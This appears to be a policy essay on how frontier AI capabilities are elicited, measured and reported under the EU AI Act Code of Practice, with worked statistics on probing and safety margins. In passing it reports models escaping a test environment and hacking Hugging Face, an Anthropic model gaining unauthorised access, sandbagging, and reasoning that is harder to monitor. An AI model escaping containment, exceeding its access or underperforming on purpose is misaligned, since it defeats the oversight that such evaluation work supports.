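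The log should include every prompt, setting, hint and model version, along with the time spent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers and evaluators should release their logs by default, with controlled access. It proposes redaction to address concerns that logs expose test questions, trade secrets or private data. These concerns are reasonable and justify limiting who reads a log, but a team still needs to keep one so that it can show what it did.

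Probing in the open part may give the model more freedom than the fixed part does, so the test environment has to be secure. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform.

### Turn the findings into new tasks

When an expert finds a prompt or tool that works, the team can add it to the standard agent. The team can also turn an unexpected ability into a new task with fixed scoring. UK AISI did something similar in 2026 when it gave Anthropic its improved prompt for Mythos 5, which Anthropic then used in a repeatable test.

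Every probed task becomes a practice task, because the experts have studied it and may have built tools around it. A team that probes ten of 40 core tasks in each round would have only ten untouched tasks left after three rounds. It has to keep writing replacements, which may well cost more than the probing.

With new tasks, scores also can't be compared directly with earlier ones. METR's example protocol reduces this problem by grouping tasks by difficulty and giving each group a fixed weight, so adding tasks to one group shouldn't change the expected score. Evaluators can check comparability more directly by running both the old and new cores for one round.

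More seriously, METR warns that a company that revises its test after a model has crossed a threshold will be under pressure to produce a version on which the model scores below it. METR proposes having independent experts examine the new test. A simple warning sign is a set of replacement tasks on which the model does worse.

The final report should give the fixed score, the estimate from probing, and the effort behind each: attempts, tokens, expert hours, and the settings that the team tried and dropped. NAAIMES also wants testers to state whether safeguards were on and which methods they used to get around them. After the 2024 pilot, the network found that a range of scores from different prompts described the model better than a single score.

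### An invented example with a threshold at 50%

Suppose a company tests a model on 40 hacking tasks and has decided in advance to add stronger safeguards if the model can solve half of them. The model solves ten tasks in the fixed test. Experts then retry ten of the 30 failed tasks, chosen at random, within a set budget, and get the model to solve two more.

If N is the number solved in the core, F the number of failures, n the number of failures probed and x the number that probing solves, the estimate is

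N + x + (F − n) × x/n

Here the estimate is 10 + 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 16 tasks, or 40%. The success rate in probing, two in ten, is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 56%. Applying this interval to the 20 unprobed tasks gives a total of 12.5 to about 23 tasks, or roughly 31% to 58%.

| Result | Share of the 40 tasks | Compared with the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | 25% | Well below |
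| Estimate with probing | 40% | Below |
| Upper end of the range | 58% | Above |

A company that used only the fixed score would conclude that the model had reached half the threshold. With the estimate, it would still release the model without the extra safeguards, but with much less room for error. Under METR's example protocol, if the 95% interval includes the threshold, testers either collect more data until it no longer does or treat the model as above the threshold. They must also correct for having looked at the results along the way.

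Suppose the company probes ten more failures and again solves two. The range narrows to between 36% and 46%, which is below the threshold. But this method applies the same rate to every unprobed task, although the last ten could by chance be easier than the rest. An exact calculation that allows for this puts the upper end at 20 tasks, or exactly 50%. For the first round, the same calculation gives 25 tasks, or 62.5%, instead of 58%. With a result this close to the threshold, the company should probe the last ten tasks so that it no longer needs an estimate.

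The first sample was probably too small. With ten probes, even the simpler method could put the upper end below 50% only if the probes solved no more than one task. Before the test, a company can calculate how many probes it needs and set aside enough expert time.

The range also doesn't account for two kinds of error. Better experts might have solved more than two of the ten, and the 40 tasks might not represent the attacks that matter. More probing by the same team on the same tasks wouldn't reduce either error.

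### Can only a fixed test support a legal standard?

Companies need to know what the law requires before they train or release a model, and a regulator has to treat them alike. METR similarly argues in its example protocol that a test supporting commitments should be possible to specify in advance, depend as little as possible on the judgement of a small group, and be checkable by an outside evaluator. Open probing does badly on all three criteria. If a regulator restricted one company's model because that company's experts found a dangerous ability, the company could fairly ask whether a competitor had passed only because the competitor's experts were less skilled.

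The best reply is that a law can regulate the procedure instead of the score. It can require a random sample of failures, a minimum number of expert hours, a complete log and a second team that tries to improve on the result, all of which an outsider can check. Fixed tests are also less objective than the argument implies, since three government institutes initially got scores more than five points apart on a test of school mathematics. Still, a company can follow a procedure without putting much effort or talent into it, and that is harder to prove than a failed score.

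The argument against relying on fixed tests is that people treat a pass as proof of safety. Attackers don't have to use the agent, prompt or budget in the protocol. METR points out that a developer can also train a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the ability. NAAIMES adds that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be the ability that matters. The UK institute said in 2024 that its tests were early warnings and that it didn't want them to label a system "safe" or "unsafe" (techUK (2024)).

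Defenders of fixed tests can answer that open probing also gives false reassurance when it finds nothing, and leaves outsiders less to check. A high score on a fixed test is good evidence of danger if the model didn't cheat. Low scores create the false reassurance, because of what they allow a company to do. METR suggests setting the threshold very low at first and, when a model crosses it, often pausing and improving the tests before taking more expensive measures.

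I find this answer convincing only if a low fixed score is never enough by itself to clear a model. In the invented example, a regulator could treat any fixed score above 50% as crossing the threshold, and require a company with a lower score to show that the upper end of its range was also below 50%. The model in the example would pass the first part of this rule but fail the second until the company had done more probing.

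Such a rule would give companies a reason to probe badly. A team of weak experts might solve none of the ten sampled tasks, and the upper end of its range would be about 40%, well below the threshold. The regulator would, at least occasionally, need a second team to probe some of the same failures. If that team solved tasks that the first couldn't, the first team's range would no longer be good evidence.

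## Reporting elicitation to the EU AI Office and having it checked

The EU Code leaves most choices about elicitation to the provider, so the AI Office relies on the Model Report to find out how hard the testers tried. A provider must submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. In the interim version, the provider has to justify the release and give the safety margin, but it doesn't have to describe the elicitation. A model can be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence for that justification.

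### What the provider hands over

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must include all test results that help to explain the model's risks, and describe how the team ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A sentence such as "we used tools and scaffolding where appropriate" arguably describes the elicitation, but doesn't give readers enough information to judge the test or repeat it. The right-hand column of the table suggests what a useful description would contain.

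| Required content | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|
| How the team elicited the model | Token limit, number of attempts, tools, scaffold and prompts for each test |
| Scores across model versions and settings | Results at several token budgets, and a score for the fewest-safeguards version |
| Comparison with human baselines, if there are any | The time and tools that the people had |
| Access and resources of the testers | Working days, computing budget and versions of the model |
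| Risk with safeguards in place, and with the model fully elicited | As much effort on getting round the safeguards as on raising the score |

The comparison in the last row shows how much the provider is relying on its safeguards. Suppose the version with the fewest safeguards completes 60% of a set of attack tasks and the public version completes 5%. The AI Office should then examine the safeguards closely, because little else protects the public. If weak elicitation had produced 10% instead of 60%, the model would have looked fairly harmless even without the safeguards. The 5% can also be too low if the testers stopped trying to bypass the safeguards sooner than an attacker would. A "fully elicited" result is in practice only the best result the provider found.

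If the Model Report is vague, the AI Office can ask for more detail. Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including "their results and strategies", for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular method.

Measure 7.4 also requires the Model Report to include any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over the publication of their findings. This requirement applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract could keep an unfavourable finding out of the Model Report. A provider that used no outside evaluators has to justify this.

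With a second team's results, a reader can also estimate how many tasks both teams missed. Suppose the provider's team gets the model to solve 12 of 40 tasks and the outside team gets it to solve 10, with eight tasks in common. The outside team has found two-thirds of the provider's 12. If it has also found two-thirds of all the tasks the model can solve, the model can solve 15, one more than the 14 the teams found between them. With only four tasks in common, the estimate would be 30. Both estimates are probably too low, because both teams are likely to find the same easy tasks.

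### What five random samples can reveal

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If these are complete transcripts, even one shows which tools the model had and what it was prompted to do. But Measure 7.3 lists completions, generations and trajectories (records of an agent's steps) as alternatives, so a provider might submit only final answers, which would hide a broken tool.

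Five samples are much less useful for finding a fault that affects only some runs. If a share f of all runs contains the fault, the chance that at least one of the five samples shows it is

1 − (1 − f)^5

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

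In the international exercise of July 2025, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of faults in the test environment. If half of all attempts had failed and the successful ones had shown no such signs, five randomly sampled attempts would have had a 29% chance of including at least one with these signs for the first model and a 67% chance for the second. Sampling only failed attempts would have raised these chances to 50% and 92%.

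The AI Office should therefore ask for extra samples of failed runs, where refusals and broken tools lower the score most. Measure 7.3 requires providers to supply a "sufficiently large number" of random samples on request but doesn't define that number. The AI Office could also choose the samples itself from a numbered list of runs, because a reader can't tell from five transcripts whether the provider picked them at random.

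More samples don't make up for a technique that nobody tried. If every run used the same poor scaffold, all 400 transcripts might look orderly and competent. An experienced reader might notice that the model kept forgetting its earlier steps, and ask whether the team had tried a scaffold that summarises them. A less experienced reader would probably conclude that the model had reached its limit.

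### How large the safety margin should be

Under Measure 4.1, providers define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail. Samwald and colleagues give under-elicitation as an example of such an error, but they don't say how large the margin should be or how to calculate it.

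For a tier that begins at a test score of T, one simple rule would treat a model with a measured score of S as below the tier only if

S + M < T

where M is the margin. The experiments described earlier don't support a single value of M, since a larger token budget or a different scaffold could add anything from about one point to about 25. A flat margin of ten points would be wasteful for some tests and far too small for others.

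Part of the margin can come from the provider's own measurements. If the score rises by b points each time the token budget doubles, and the attacker can afford a budget t_a when the testers used t, the allowance for tokens is

M_tokens = b × log₂(t_a / t)

UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, described earlier, implies a b of about 5.4 points per doubling. Suppose a provider tests at 10 million tokens per attempt, and the attacker it has named could afford 80 million. The difference is three doublings, or about 16 points. If prices are likely to halve before the next assessment, the provider should add another doubling, for a total of about 22 points. A model that scored 25% would then have an adjusted score of about 47%, which is still below a threshold of 50% but leaves only 3 points to cover a better scaffold, a better prompt and chance variation from a small task set.

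In that position, the provider would do better to run the test at 80 million tokens and replace most of the allowance with a measurement. The margin should generally cover what the team couldn't test, and a large allowance for something it could easily have tested suggests poor planning. The estimate of b comes from small samples on one type of task, so a provider should measure it again for its own model.

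A scaffold that nobody has invented yet is harder to allow for. Measure 4.1 mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which suggests a method. For each earlier model, the provider can subtract the score at release from the best score that anyone has since achieved on the same tasks. It can then use the largest of these gaps as its margin. If the new model resembles the n earlier ones, the chance that its own gap will be larger is about 1 in n + 1, which is 10% with nine earlier models and 5% with 19.

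Few companies have 19 comparable models, and a new model may not resemble the earlier ones. In the joint tests of 2024, a limit of 100 messages hardly affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet but may have held back o1, so a margin based on the older model could have been too small. The later scores are also lower bounds. Even so, a company using this method has to compare its past judgements with later results, which it doesn't have to do if it chooses a margin by feel.

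The provider also decides how to express the risk. Samwald and colleagues allow labels such as "moderate" and "critical" as well as numbers, but a margin is difficult to check on a scale of labels. One workable margin would be to prepare for the next tier up whenever the evidence is thin.

A provider that wants to release its model has an incentive to elicit its capabilities weakly and choose a narrow margin, because both make the model look safer. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include details of the margin. The AI Office should also ask how the provider calculated the margin and what result would have stopped the release.

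### When a better method makes the report out of date

A new elicitation technique can undermine a Model Report even if the model hasn't changed. Under Measure 7.6, providers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples of such grounds are developments that materially improve evaluation methods, new tools for the model, and more computing power when it runs.

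UK AISI's March 2026 finding that cyber scores kept rising well beyond the usual token limits is a plausible trigger for an update. A provider that had relied on cyber tests capped at 2 million tokens would have had good reason to repeat them. Measure 7.6 requires such an update within a "reasonable amount of time" but sets no fixed deadline. But when the provider itself changes the model, for instance by giving it new tools, it must complete the new assessment before customers get the change.

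The margin also affects this duty. If a new scaffold adds 6 points, a provider that had allowed 20 for under-elicitation can argue that its justification still holds, but one that had allowed 5 can't. Measure 7.2 also requires providers to give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A provider could meet this requirement with a precise condition, such as "if anyone gets the model to solve more than 45% of these tasks". The AI Office could then check for itself whether an update was due.

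For their most capable models, providers must also update the report every six months. One exception applies when the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report. A provider that hasn't modified its model would have a weak claim to this exception if outsiders had since found ways to elicit much stronger abilities from it, because the separate duty on better evaluation methods would still apply.

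### What companies tell the public

Measure 10.2 requires only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards in the public summary, and it doesn't mention elicitation. Providers can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Most of what outsiders know about elicitation therefore comes from system cards, in which companies choose how much to explain.

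In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation duties in Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information for three of the eight developers.

| Lever | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and computing time | Five attempts in a virology test; flexible token limits in cyber tests | 12 attempts in cyber tests; repeated runs in tests of AI self-improvement | 10–50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 in tests of deceptive behaviour |
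| Tools and scaffold | Code editor and terminal in cyber tests; agent tools in tests on weapons | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds in cyber, machine-learning and deception tests |
| Prompts | Revised after staff studied failures | Adapted "where relevant" | Adapted in weapons and cyber tests |
| Fewest-safeguards version | Used in weapons tests | Used "where relevant" | None listed |
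| Fine-tuning to raise ability | None listed | Custom training "where relevant", purpose not always clear | None listed |

Google DeepMind reported the number and length of runs in its machine-learning tests, a practice other developers could copy. It listed 43 runs of 45 minutes for some tests and 16 runs of two hours for others. Readers can see that both add up to about 32 hours, divided into many short attempts or fewer long ones.

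As the institute summarises them, none of the three sets of disclosures would let an outsider repeat the whole test. OpenAI didn't specify which evaluations used which techniques, so a reader can't reconstruct the set-up behind a given score. Anthropic was more specific, but an outsider would need the version of the model without safeguards to repeat its weapons tests. A researcher could try the cyber tests with similar tools, but any difference in results might come from the scaffold.

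The institute marked elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have done elicitation without describing it. Meta hasn't signed the Code, and xAI's Grok 4 was on sale before the duties in the AI Act took effect. Anyone can download Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6, so outsiders can at least test those three models from scratch.

Some 2026 system cards give more detail on particular choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points to the card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counts refusals as successes in tests of ability. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and declines 40, it scores 70% by OpenAI's method, 30% if refusals count as failures, and 50% if testers exclude refusals.

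OpenAI's choice is cautious because it prevents a refusal from hiding a dangerous ability. But it doesn't correct for a poor scaffold on the 30 failed tasks, and it could make a model trained to refuse more often look more capable. Running the version with the fewest safeguards on the 40 declined tasks would show how many it can solve. If a company can't do that, it should publish the number of refusals so that readers can calculate all three scores.

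Martino Lena also notes that, according to the card, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. This makes transcripts less useful for spotting a model that underperforms on purpose. To repeat the Astra tests, an outsider would need to know the number of attempts, the tools and any fine-tuning used, but the article doesn't cover these.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is more helpful on the test discussed earlier, which measures whether a model can control its written reasoning. An outsider could follow the method, but to check the score they would need the improved prompt and access to the model's full reasoning.

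Companies remain difficult to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks. It also finds that providers pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes than to ordinary public releases. These programmes give approved users special access, which can change the risk, so a score for the ordinary version may be a poor measure of what those users can do.

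Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which providers make judgements that science alone can't settle. Providers would be free to choose at each step but would explain their choice. For elicitation, the list could include how to score refusals, which attacker to match and when to stop tuning. Measure 10.1 already gives the AI Office access to key decisions on request, but each provider can record them in its own way, and the public doesn't see them. A common list would make the records much easier to compare, though a company could still give a bland reason for a weak choice.

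### What outside evaluators can check after release

Measure 3.5 lets outsiders look for what the original test missed. After release, a provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chains of thought of both where these exist. An evaluator could rerun the published test on the version with the fewest safeguards, then try a better scaffold and measure how much the score changes.

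Evaluators can also publish what they find. The provider must not retaliate against them as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. A provider could easily invoke that exception for a new way of eliciting a dangerous ability.

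The provider writes and must publish the criteria for selecting evaluators, and it decides how many evaluators are adequate. Models with "similarly safe or safer" status are exempt.

The AI Office has begun to define who is qualified for this work. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system scores the evaluators' expertise and their managerial, financial and operational independence from the provider. The Commission published its replies to the experts in October and said its views could change. A common score would make it harder for a provider to pick a friendly but inexperienced team, or to claim that it couldn't find a qualified one.

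### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include model evaluation. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

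Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access to models, the handling of their recommendations, and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name the recipients. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation.

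OpenAI and Anthropic later received information requests too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story of 14 October, says the two companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests followed the Hugging Face hack mentioned earlier and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

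These accounts don't mention elicitation, although the questions on outside evaluation and Article 55 may have touched on it. They also report no fine and no model evaluation by the AI Office itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a separate body from the AI Office, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, but it gives no details of ENISA's tools, token budgets or results.

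Cornelißen explains that the Commission can fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information, and for refusing access to a model. A company formally asked for the number of attempts and the token limit in a test would therefore have a stronger reason to answer accurately than it would in a voluntary exchange. Before ordering corrective measures, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue, in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider could, for example, commit to repeating a weak test with a larger budget.

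The number of companies to supervise is small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) adds Amazon and Mistral AI to the signatories named earlier. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published an account of how its practices match the Code, but a company's own account can't replace a check of its tests.

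Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team, and that the Commission had proposed another 38 posts. That may be enough staff for a serious check of transcripts. If ten providers each submitted 20 evaluations and the AI Office read 59 samples from each evaluation, it would read 11,800 transcripts. At half an hour per transcript, this would take one person about three and a half years, or the whole safety team roughly a month. Rerunning tests and searching for better scaffolds would take much longer and require more specialised skills.

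The AI Office has some help with this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. It also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers. An employee could use it to report that the company dropped a scaffold because it raised the score too much, which no sample of transcripts would show.

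Official guidance on the Code is also growing, but it does not yet address the hardest questions about elicitation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for managing risk. A similar checklist for Appendix 3.2 could list the attacker's budget, the scores at several token limits and the margin calculation as items to report.

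The next step may be to put evaluators inside the companies. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. This gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's over an extended period. They could see the failed runs, abandoned prompts and internal arguments that a Model Report may leave out, and would have time to try their own methods. The workshop will discuss what evaluators may publish, how long a provider may delay publication, and whether evaluators' reports should indicate what the provider removed.
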